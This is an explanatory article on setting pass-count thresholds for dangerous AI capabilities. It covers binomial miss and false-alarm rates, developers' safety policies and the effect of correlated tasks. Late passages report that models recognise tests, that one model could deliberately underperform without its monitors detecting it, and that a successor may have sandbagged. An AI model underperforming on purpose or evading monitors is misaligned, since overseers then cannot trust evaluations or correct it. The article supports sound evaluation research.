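# Setting pass-count thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities when tasks are correlated

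## What a pass-count rule decides and how it can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks that require that skill and record which ones it completes, much as they would with an ordinary AI benchmark. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on these results when they decide whether to release a model.

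Developers often publish safety policies with if-then commitments, in which they promise to add specified protections if a model turns out to have a specified ability. These protections might include closer monitoring of users or tighter security around the model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would need to run it). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

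Heavy protections take money and time, so a developer has reason to reserve them for the models that need them, but nobody can yet identify those models by inspecting their internals. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that indirect tests and expert judgement are the only ways to estimate what a model can do. The paper also recommends setting the threshold while the evaluation is still being designed, so that experts don't argue about where it was after they have seen the score.

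A pass-count rule is about the simplest way to turn test results into a decision. The testers fix a task battery, a set of *n* tasks meant to judge one dangerous capability, and mark each task as passed or failed. The rule flags the model if it passes at least *k* tasks, where *k* is the cut-off (exam writers call it a cut score). The rule ignores everything else in the results, including which tasks the model passed and how close it came on the others. With a cut-off of 10, a model that passes 9 tasks out of 20 gets the same verdict as a model that passes none.

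From here on, "pass" always means that the model completed the task. Passing is the bad outcome, because a model that passes enough tasks in a dangerous-capability battery is held back, at least until the protections are in place. Anthropic's first safety policy uses the word in this sense and in the opposite one: a product "passed" expert red-teaming (a deliberate search for ways to make it do harm) if the experts failed to get anything dangerous out of it.

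### Capability, threshold and score

A pass count describes performance on tasks, but the developer wants to know about the world outside the test. Gekker and colleagues give an example that shows how wide this gap is. A decision-maker fears that a programmer working at a critical infrastructure site, with no background in security, could use an AI system to attack it from within. The capability of concern is then lateral movement, which means getting from one machine on a network to others. The level judged dangerous might be doing this with a good chance of escaping standard security software. To express that level as a score, testers have to build a number of practice networks, say twenty, and choose how many successes will represent it.

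That last step is an inference, and it can fail. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators routinely present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences that depend on an unstated theory of what it means to be capable. Adding up correct answers, for instance, treats every question as equally informative about the underlying ability, and a pass-count rule does the same with tasks.

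A dispute over Anthropic's first policy shows what can happen when a document doesn't distinguish a capability from the score used to test for it. The main text of Anthropic (2023) put a model in the third safety tier, which demands stronger security, if the model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in an appendix. The appendix described five tasks, including planting a backdoor in an open-source language model and adding an admin page to a web framework. But Anthropic offered them "as examples and as placeholders" and said they would almost certainly change. It did fix the kind of task, which had to be a simpler precursor to full autonomous replication that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

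The three-pass rule can be read in two ways. If the five tasks define the threshold, a model is dangerous by definition when it passes at least three of them, so the test cannot be wrong. If the threshold is a 50% success rate across the whole class of such tasks, the five are only a sample, and the result can be wrong. For example, a model that would pass 60% of the whole class would pass fewer than three of five randomly drawn tasks about 32% of the time.

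This argument continued in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, after Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024. A critic objected that Anthropic's evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus had treated the threshold as only a "yellow line". An Anthropic employee replied that this was a difference of terminology. A yellow line is the score past which the company can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, the "red line", so it should be set lower than the red line. Another participant reread the text, found it confusing, and concluded that the red line had always been the wider class of tasks. The critic then withdrew the objection.

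That participant still seems right to have complained that either the five-task score was a poor yellow line, or Anthropic had come to think the five tasks were easier than most in their class and had not said so. If the tasks were typical of the class, a 50% threshold on the sample is no lower than a 50% threshold on the class, so the warning margin has to come from somewhere else. Anthropic did count a task as passed if one attempt in ten succeeded, which supplies some margin. The company later acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous about whether it could change the tasks without amending the text.

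The wider reading fits the document better, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have called the tasks placeholders if they were the definition. It is also the only reading under which it makes sense to ask how often the rule is wrong.

Defining the threshold as a capability, with no score attached, avoids this confusion but creates other problems. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes capabilities in words, and the company says there that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The wording can also be ambiguous, and Anthropic had already needed to clarify in version 3.1 whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) complains that, across the industry, outsiders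 find it hard to check thresholds that have no agreed test. With a published pass-count rule, a third party can at least count the passes.

### Misses and false alarms

Because a model's score is not the same as its capability, a pass-count rule can be wrong in two ways. A miss occurs when the rule does not flag a model that has the dangerous capability, and a false alarm occurs when it flags a model that lacks it. A miss endangers the public because a capable model that does badly on the battery is released under protections meant for a weaker one. In a licensing exam, by contrast, the public is endangered when someone passes who should have failed.

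False alarms also do harm. Gekker and colleagues mention needless limits on useful models and a loss of trust in the evaluation, which may matter later when the danger is real. But a false alarm tends to get noticed. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model triggered a threshold, the company had to have the next tier's security measures running before it continued training. If those measures were not ready, it had to pause and analyse whether the evaluation had been too conservative, in which case it could write a new one. The policy also covered a miss discovered after release, by halting deployment to new customers, but a result below the threshold doesn't prompt anyone to look for a miss.

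Some misses come from systematic problems rather than bad luck. Testers may do a poor job of elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic warned that a model trained to be harmless might refuse a task it could have done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and behave differently in it. These problems lower scores, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case.

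Other errors come from chance, both in which tasks went into the battery and in how the model's attempts turned out. These are the errors we can account for with arithmetic.

### The binomial model

Let *p* be the probability that a given model passes a task in the battery. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every task, and that the tasks are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the odds on another. The probability of exactly *x* passes in *n* tasks is then

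$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}$$

The product $p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}$ is the chance of any one particular pattern of *x* passes and *n* − *x* failures, and $\binom{n}{x}=\frac{n!}{x!(n-x)!}$ counts the patterns. The rule flags the model if *X* is *k* or more, so the chance of a flag is the sum of these terms from *k* up to *n*:

$$F(p)=\sum_{x=k}^{n}\binom{n}{x}p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}$$

For a dangerous model the miss rate is 1 − *F*(*p*). For a safe one the false alarm rate is *F*(*p*).

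Factory inspectors have long used this calculation. In an example from *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, an inspector draws 52 items from a large shipment and accepts the shipment if 3 or fewer are defective. A shipment with 2% defective items is accepted 98% of the time, and one with 10% is still accepted 22% of the time. The plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true share of defects. A passed task corresponds to a defective item, so the miss rate is the inspector's "consumer's risk" (accepting a bad shipment) and the false alarm rate is the "producer's risk" (rejecting a good one). For a pass-count rule, it is more natural to plot the chance of a flag, which is one minus the chance of acceptance. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*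 (2024), a theoretical model of this kind of testing, is built on a similar function, which gives the detection rate at each level of danger under test.

Suppose a battery has 20 tasks and a cut-off of 10, and a dangerous model passes each task with probability 0.6 and a safe model with probability 0.4. These figures are invented but plausible, and they describe tasks that distinguish the two models, though not sharply. On average the dangerous model passes 12 tasks and the safe one 8, so the cut-off is halfway between the averages. Each count typically differs from its average by a little over 2. The curve for this rule is as follows.

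| True success rate per task | Chance that the rule flags the model |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.8% |
| 0.6 | 87.2% |
| 0.7 | 98.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% |

The rule misses the dangerous model 12.8% of the time and raises a false alarm over the safe one 24.5% of the time. An ideal rule would flag every model at or above the dangerous level and none below it. With this rule, the chance of being flagged rises gradually with a model's success rate, and the outcome is least predictable in the middle of the range. If danger began at a success rate of 0.5, a model that only just reached that level would escape the rule 41% of the time. A miss rate therefore means little unless we know which dangerous model it refers to.

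Moving the cut-off changes both errors, in opposite directions.

| Cut-off *k* (of 20) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| 9 | 5.7% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| 11 | 24.5% | 12.8% |
| 12 | 40.4% | 5.7% |
| 13 | 58.4% | 2.1% |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 reduces misses from about one in eight to about one in fifty, but the rule then flags more than half of all safe models. Raising it from 10 to 11 exactly swaps the two error rates, because 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from one half. No cut-off brings both rates below 12%. The rule "at least half the tasks" is therefore only one possible trade-off between the two errors, and in this example it allows fewer misses than false alarms.

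These rates are also easy to confuse with the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, which depends on how common dangerous models are. If one model in ten were dangerous, a flag from the 10-of-20 rule would raise the probability from 10% to about 28%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to just under 2%.

To reduce both errors together, testers need more tasks or tasks on which dangerous and safe models differ more. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the same 20 tasks and the same cut-off give a miss rate of 1.7% and a false alarm rate of 4.8%. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a result is evidence only to the extent that the two kinds of model would produce it at different rates. A procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models cannot tell them apart from safe ones if it also works on 90%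 of safe models. If it works on only 10% of safe models, a single failed attempt is as strong evidence of safety as a clean run of about 4,400 prompts on a benchmark that has to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in two thousand.

NIST's method for setting the number of tasks is to choose the two success rates and the error allowed at each, then solve for the number of tasks and the cut-off together. Holding both errors under 5% at success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 takes roughly 67 tasks with a cut-off of 34, which is more than three times the size of the original battery. Kaur lists three things a safety test needs: a sufficient sample size, test inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use, and results that hold beyond the particular items tested. Adding tasks does not by itself ensure the last two. The figure of 67 also assumes that every added task is independent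 of the rest, and a battery whose tasks tend to be passed or failed together would need more.

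## Pass-count rules in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers have used pass-count rules on batteries of fewer than 67 tasks. One rule in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) covers five tasks, and another covers six classes of task. A rule in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the report on the model's tests published at its release, covers 42 tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on 12 hard hacking challenges and 13 harder ones.

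| Model and battery | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, autonomy | 5 | Success in at least 10% of attempts, normally ten | 3 | Failed at least 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, cyber | 6 classes | Success in at least 1 of 5 attempts | 2, plus expert agreement | Below the cut-off |
| Claude Opus 4, hard software problems | 42 | Passes averaged over 10 runs | More than 21 | 16.6 |
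| Gemini 3 Pro, hard cyber challenges | 12 | Success in at least 1 of 75 attempts | No number given | 11, alert threshold met |
| Gemini 3 Pro, end-to-end attacks | 13 | At least one full success | No number given | 0 |

### Anthropic's indicators for Claude 3

The autonomy battery was the five tasks in the appendix to Anthropic's first policy. Two were the backdoor tasks. In the other three, the model had to steal users' keys from a mock online service, set up a counterfeit of Anthropic's service, and write a simple worm that would spread to undefended machines. The warning indicator was passing at least three of the five tasks.

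This rule counted one success in ten attempts as a pass, so it was much easier to trigger than the policy's "50% aggregate success rate" suggests. A model that succeeded once in ten attempts at each of three tasks, and never at the other two, would have triggered the warning with an average success rate of 6%.

Anthropic reported that the model had failed at least three of the five tasks and was clearly below the threshold, but did not give a success rate for each task. The model had passed a simplified version of the counterfeit-service task that did not require registering a misspelled domain and running the service there. On one of the backdoor tasks, it got an open-source language model running and trained a smaller one on data it had made, but it could not fix the errors in training the full-size model on several processors.

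The testers sometimes began with easier versions of the tasks. This is a sensible way to save effort, since a model that fails the easier version would almost certainly fail the full one, and the testers need to run the full task only if the model passes. They also sometimes stopped before ten attempts when the model was making no progress. That is riskier because they might have missed a rare success in the remaining attempts, and the error rates of the three-of-five rule depend partly on how well the testers know the success rate on each task.

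For biology, Anthropic set thresholds for improvement rather than a pass count. Either of two results would have triggered the indicator. One was an increase of more than 25% in the accuracy of people without expert training on questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with people using only Google. The other was a 25% increase over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets. These percentages are ambiguous, because a 25% increase on a score of 40% could mean a score of 50% or 65%. Anthropic said that strict pass/fail criteria were hard to define with confidence, so it had set fairly low thresholds, and crossing one would lead to expert discussion and a close reading of transcripts. The model stayed below both thresholds. It did worse than Claude 2.1 on some of the biological design tests, which Anthropic suspected was due to its own elicitation.

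Under the cyber rule, a model reached the threshold only if it succeeded in two of six classes of task and Anthropic's security researchers judged that the successful transcripts showed the intuition of a professional. The tasks involved finding an advanced vulnerability in a codebase or writing a working exploit for one. The model scored 30% on one of the discovery tasks, which is above one in five. The advisers discounted this result because the model had needed substantial hints and the test started with the attacker already at the difficult last step. Anthropic mentioned no success in a second class, so the model would probably have stayed below the threshold on the count alone.

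A review like this one can cancel a flag but cannot add one, so it raises the miss rate and lowers the false alarm rate. The 10-of-20 rule from the previous section missed 12.8% of dangerous models and raised a false alarm over 24.5% of safe ones. If reviewers see only the flagged models, and clear one in ten of the dangerous ones and seven in ten of the safe ones, the miss rate rises to 21.5% and the false alarm rate falls to 7.4%. Both rates are lower than if the cut-off were raised to 11, which gives a miss rate of 24.5% and a false alarm rate of 12.8%, because the reviewers use information that the count leaves out. But the miss rate of the count alone understates how often the whole procedure misses a dangerous model.

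### Averages and single successes

The rule for Claude Opus 4 instead set a threshold of an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. Anthropic used 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, choosing ones that human annotators thought would take an engineer more than an hour. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 problems, or about 40%.

An average gives little weight to rare successes. A model that solves each of the 42 problems one time in ten would average about 4 out of 42, far below the threshold. If one success in ten attempts counted as a pass, as in the Claude 3 autonomy rule, the same model would pass about 27 of the 42, well above the halfway mark. Which method is better depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success, but a model trusted to do a researcher's job has to succeed most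 of the time.

Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4's capabilities in biology required the third tier of protections, so it applied them as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's policy has two kinds of threshold. A critical capability level is the ability at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm without added protections. An alert threshold is an earlier warning, meant to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the company's next assessment. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind defines the critical level without a task count, as giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

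The company tested for it with challenges in which the model breaks into a practice system and captures a "flag" hidden there. Each of the 12 hard challenges covers a single step, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models.

A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once, so the results depend heavily on the number of attempts, which ranged from 10 to 200 across models and difficulty levels. A model that succeeds at a challenge 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of solving it within 10 attempts, 53% within 75 and 87% within 200. But more attempts don't seem to explain the rise from 6 to 11, because Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200. Gemini 3 Pro did have more steps per attempt and better tools, including web search, and Google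 DeepMind warned that these differences prevent a strict comparison.

On two of the 11 challenges it solved, the model found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. The company counted both to be cautious. Without them the score would have been 9 of 12. The report does not give the threshold as a number, so an outsider can tell that it is no higher than 11, but not whether 9 would still have set off the alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which might mean that 6 was enough, but the company had since retired some of its other cyber tests, and those may have contributed to the earlier alert.

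Google DeepMind had expected the 12 challenges to become too easy, so it commissioned 13 more, each simulating a whole attack from reconnaissance through several break-ins. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level, but 13 failures are strong evidence only if a dangerous model would be unlikely to fail them all. Its cybersecurity experts made the final determination. The company still kept its protections against cyber misuse, which reduces the harm if the experts were wrong.

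The count was therefore one input to a larger judgement. Another set of tests in the same report was even less connected to a rule. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without detection, but Google DeepMind called this area exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic moved further towards overall judgement in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. It now makes its case in regular risk reports, which cover what its models can do, how they could cause harm and how well its protections work. Test scores are part of the evidence, but no score is decisive.

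The company explained the change mostly by its experience with biology. Its models were passing most of the quick tests it could run, so those tests could no longer support an argument that the risk was low. Passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, since answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. Slower studies, in which people attempt real laboratory work with a model's help, gave ambiguous results, and by the time one finished, developers had stronger models. A fixed threshold on the quick tests would have flagged every new model while giving the company little information about any of them.

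Google DeepMind had made a similar move in September 2025, when it revised its framework to assess the additional harm a model might cause in the world, rather than mainly its capability in isolation. OpenAI also defines its thresholds in words. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. To turn the first condition into a pass-count rule, OpenAI would have to decide how many systems count as "many", and out of how many tried.

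The companies made decisions about their newest models in this way too. OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra using both automated benchmarks and expert assessment, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept that rating for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and added a High rating for AI self-improvement, the first it had given to a publicly released model.

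Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, did not reach its second biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the system cards of most major models, agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but objected to how Anthropic had reached it. He described the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and asked Anthropic to specify what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

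Someone could cite the biology results to argue either that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. Expert teams used the model to write research reports, and graders estimated that reproducing them without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of 16 participants in one exercise, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

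One of Anthropic's thresholds does contain a number, but a number is of limited help when the best estimate is just below it and the range of uncertainty extends well above it. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the new model did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed strongly. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

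### Fixed rules or overall judgement

Saturation is probably the best reason to prefer judgement to a pass-count rule. If a model solves 11 of 12 challenges, its successor can solve only one more. By Kaur's reasoning, testers learn almost nothing from a pass when safe and dangerous models both pass nearly everything. Developers who keep the old cut-off will get a false alarm with every release, and may learn to ignore the alarms.

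Someone who favours fixed rules can answer that saturation is a reason to replace the tasks and set a new cut-off. Google DeepMind had its 13 harder challenges ready when Gemini 3 Pro saturated the old ones. It could have announced beforehand how many solved challenges would count as reaching the critical level, which would have made the result of zero more persuasive. This answer works less well for biology, because new exam questions won't help if the doubt is whether exam questions measure the danger at all, and the laboratory studies that might settle it are slow and expensive.

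Judgement also lets testers use information that a pass count discards. The experts who looked at Claude 3's 30% score knew about the hints, and those who looked at Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts could consider whether they mattered. Judgement does not always favour release. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions during training. OpenAI acted without waiting for the model to reach a set score, and its final assessment, published with the model in September, confirmed the concern.

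Part of the argument for fixing the rule in advance is that outsiders can hold a company accountable by checking a score against a published cut-off. When the threshold is written in prose and the company decides based on everything it knows, critics can say only that they would have decided differently, as Mowshowitz did over AI research.

Timing matters too, because a company usually makes the judgement when the model is finished, delay is most expensive, and everyone involved knows which answer allows the launch to go ahead. At Google DeepMind, for example, the decision to launch Gemini 3 Pro went through an internal approval process. This does not mean that the experts were dishonest. But a cut-off chosen a year earlier, by people who did not know what the model would score, is harder to adjust to get a convenient answer, which is why Gekker and colleagues want thresholds set at the design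 stage.

Google DeepMind's biology results illustrate the critics' concern. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the older framework. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally stronger model, did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks. The company said that the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept the protections on. It may well be right about the calibration, since further analysis had shown that Deep Think was below the critical level too. But a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between the two results came from the model and how much from the new threshold.

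Defenders of judgement reply that a fixed rule only moves discretion to places where it is harder to see. Testers still choose the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and each of these choices can push a score below a known cut-off. A company that wanted to stay under three passes out of five could try less hard to get the best out of the model. It can also rewrite the rule. In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate protections were in place, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. The promise had been as firm as any in the industry and was meant to resist such pressure.

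This reply is right about where the discretion goes, but it doesn't show that judgement is any safer. A company under commercial pressure can bias an overall assessment at least as easily as it can bias a test, and the assessment depends on the same tests. Publishing a rule also lets people see when a company backs away from it. People could object to Anthropic's change because they could compare the old text with the new.

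Models that recognise tests can make both pass-count rules and expert judgement less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform on an evaluation, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) raises the possibility that the next model, whose scores on one level of biology tests had dropped slightly, was also underperforming deliberately. A pass-count rule would make no allowance for this. Experts might suspect it, but they rely largely on transcripts of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI found less informative for Astra than for its predecessor. Google DeepMind looked for deliberate underperformance in Gemini 3 Pro and found none, though in several transcripts the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment.

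Most of the rules above already combine a fixed threshold with expert judgement to some extent, and how they do so matters more than the choice between the two. In the Claude 3 cyber rule, experts could overrule a high count but had no formal way to flag a model with a low one, so their judgement could add misses but not prevent them. A safer arrangement would let experts flag a model at any score, and keep protections in place after a high count until the developer had published its reasons for removing them. This would cause more false alarms, but it would keep the fixed rule as a minimum while letting experts act on evidence that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

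### What the STREAM standard asks for

Outsiders can judge these arrangements only if developers report enough about them. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, sets out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological evaluations. For each evaluation, the developer should explain which threat the test is relevant to and whether any level of performance would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. If so, it should state and justify that level. The developer should also report the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score, and explain what results would have changed its overall conclusion.

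STREAM does not require a pass-count rule. A developer that relies on overall judgement can comply by saying that no single score was decisive and describing the evidence that would have led to the opposite decision. This is close to what Mowshowitz asked of Anthropic, and it partly meets the demand for accountability without overstating a test's precision.

The standard covers only chemistry and biology, but its criteria make sense for other risks. Anthropic's autonomy rule for Claude 3 would meet them fairly well, since the company specified the cut-off and defined a pass in advance, though it did not report the results for each task. By contrast, Google DeepMind reports the score and the number of attempts for its cyber tests, but not the number of solved challenges that would trigger the alert. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the alert would miss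 a dangerous model.

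## How correlation between tasks changes the error rates

Even with a published cut-off, an outsider could use the binomial model to calculate the miss rate only if the tasks were independent, which they rarely are in real batteries. Two of the five tasks in Anthropic's autonomy battery for Claude 3 asked the model to plant a backdoor in a language model. A model that cannot get a training run working on several processors will probably fail both, so it would have to pass all three remaining tasks to trigger the warning.

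The correlation *r* between two tasks measures how strongly their results are related. If a model passes each task with probability *p*, it passes both with probability $p^2+r\,p(1-p)$. With *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 1/6, this is 40%, compared with 36% for independent tasks. A model that passes one of the tasks therefore has a 67% chance of passing the other, up from 60%. The effect is small for one pair, but it adds up across the 190 pairs in a battery of 20 tasks.

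### Signal and residual correlation

Suppose testers give a 20-task hacking battery to a large group of models and find an average correlation of 1/6 between tasks. One explanation is that some of the models are better hackers than others. The good ones pass more of everything and the poor ones fail more of everything, which is what testers want to see. In that case the correlation is signal, and the Spearman-Brown formula from psychology gives the reliability of the total score:

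$$\text{reliability}=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 20 tasks and *r* = 1/6, the reliability is 0.80, which means that scores on a second battery of 20 similar tasks would correlate at about 0.80 with scores on this one. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same formula to predict the reliability of a panel of five AI judges, and cautions that the formula treats any added judge as interchangeable with the existing ones. The formula treats tasks added to a battery the same way.

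Another explanation is that the tasks have something in common besides hacking. They may all run in the same command-line tool, follow the same template or give way to the same trick. Models that cope well with the tool then do well across the whole battery, however good they are at hacking. Here the correlation is noise, and 20 results contain a lot of repetition. The effective number of tasks, which is the number of independent tasks that would carry as much information, is

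$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}=\frac{20}{1+19/6}=4.8$$

The two formulas differ only by a factor of *r*, since 4.8 divided by 6 is 0.80. The same table of passes and failures can therefore describe a fairly reliable test of hacking or a battery worth fewer than five tasks, and testers cannot determine which from the average correlation. Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used index of a test's consistency, has the same limitation. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out that for a fixed number of questions, alpha depends only on the average correlation between them. The paper warns that AI systems imitating survey respondents could score well on alpha because their answers "move in lockstep", without reproducing the variety of real people.

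Residual correlation is the part of the correlation between tasks that the target capability does not explain. Only this part affects a miss rate, because a miss rate describes models at a given level of capability, and capability does not vary among them. From here on, *r* means residual correlation.

On general benchmarks, much of the correlation between tasks seems to come from a broad ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores. But that ability may not be the one a battery is meant to test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) concluded that the dominant factor in this kind of analysis appears to be a proxy for model size, and removed it using a statistical model that separates size from capability. If large models pass hacking tasks partly because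 they are good at following long instructions, that part of the correlation is residual for a hacking battery.

Researchers disagree about how much correlation remains after accounting for ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. After allowing for a general ability and a separate skill on each benchmark, they still found pairs of questions whose results were correlated. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found little leftover correlation on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with an average of 0.004 and only about 1% of pairs above 0.20. At that average, a 20-task battery would still be equivalent to 18.6 independent tasks.

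Both of these studies used large benchmarks of mostly short questions. Dangerous-capability batteries are much smaller, and their tasks often share practice networks, tools and authors, so their residual correlation is probably higher. In METR's data on long software tasks, 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, groups of tasks that share a template, environment, tool or skill. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses those data, giving less weight to each task from a large family and calculating uncertainty by resampling whole families. Jo and Wilson argue that test theories developed for people treat errors as random once ability is fixed, whereas wording, settings and context can shift an AI model's results systematically. Such shifts are a more general reason to expect residual correlation.

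The figure of 1/6 used below is an illustration, since estimating the real value for a battery is a problem of its own.

### How correlation spreads out the scores

Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so that the pass count *X* is the sum of *n* such results. Each result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum also includes the covariance between every pair of results, counted once in each order. There are *n*(*n* − 1) of these terms, each equal to *rp*(1 − *p*), so

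$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=np(1-p)+n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)=np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

In the example with 20 tasks and a cut-off of 10, the dangerous model passes each task with probability 0.6. Correlation leaves its average score at 12 but raises the variance from 4.8 to 20, which raises the standard deviation from about 2.2 to about 4.5. The rule misses the model if it scores 9 or lower, and 9 is only 3 below the average.

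Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective number of tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this calculation to a panel of nine AI judges. As a check, the paper also divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which avoids assuming that every pair is equally correlated. For tasks, this second figure is never larger than the first, and it is smaller when a cluster of tasks is much more alike than the rest.

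The variance does not by itself give an error rate, because that depends on the whole distribution of scores. A common choice is the beta-binomial model. Each model that takes the battery has its own success rate θ on tasks of this kind, and given θ, the tasks are independent. The values of θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *p* is that mean. Two tasks go together only because they share θ, so their covariance equals this variance and

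$$r=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

The chance of exactly *x* passes is

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}\frac{B(x+a,\;n-x+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

where *B* is the beta function.

Suppose the dangerous models' success rates follow a Beta(3,2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.6 and gives a correlation of 1/6 between tasks. These models are all equally capable and would succeed 60% of the time over a wide enough range of hacking tasks. On this battery, with its particular tool, some succeed more often than that and others less often. The safe models' success rates follow the mirror image, Beta(2,3), which has a mean of 0.4.

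*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses the same kind of model for clusters of questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. In the paper's simulations of small tests, conventional error bars were too narrow even after the usual correction for clustering.

With Beta(3,2) and 20 tasks, the probability of *x* passes is (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2)(21 − *x*)/21,252. Summing this over 0 to 9 passes gives a miss rate of 6,270/21,252, or 29.5%, more than double the earlier 12.8%. The false alarm rate rises from 24.5% to 36.3%.

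| Cut-off (of 20) | Misses, independent | Misses, *r* = 1/6 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, *r* = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6% | 13.0% | 75.0% | 59.3% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 51.4% |
| 10 | 12.8% | 29.5% | 24.5% | 36.3% |
| 12 | 40.4% | 43.7% | 5.7% | 23.3% |
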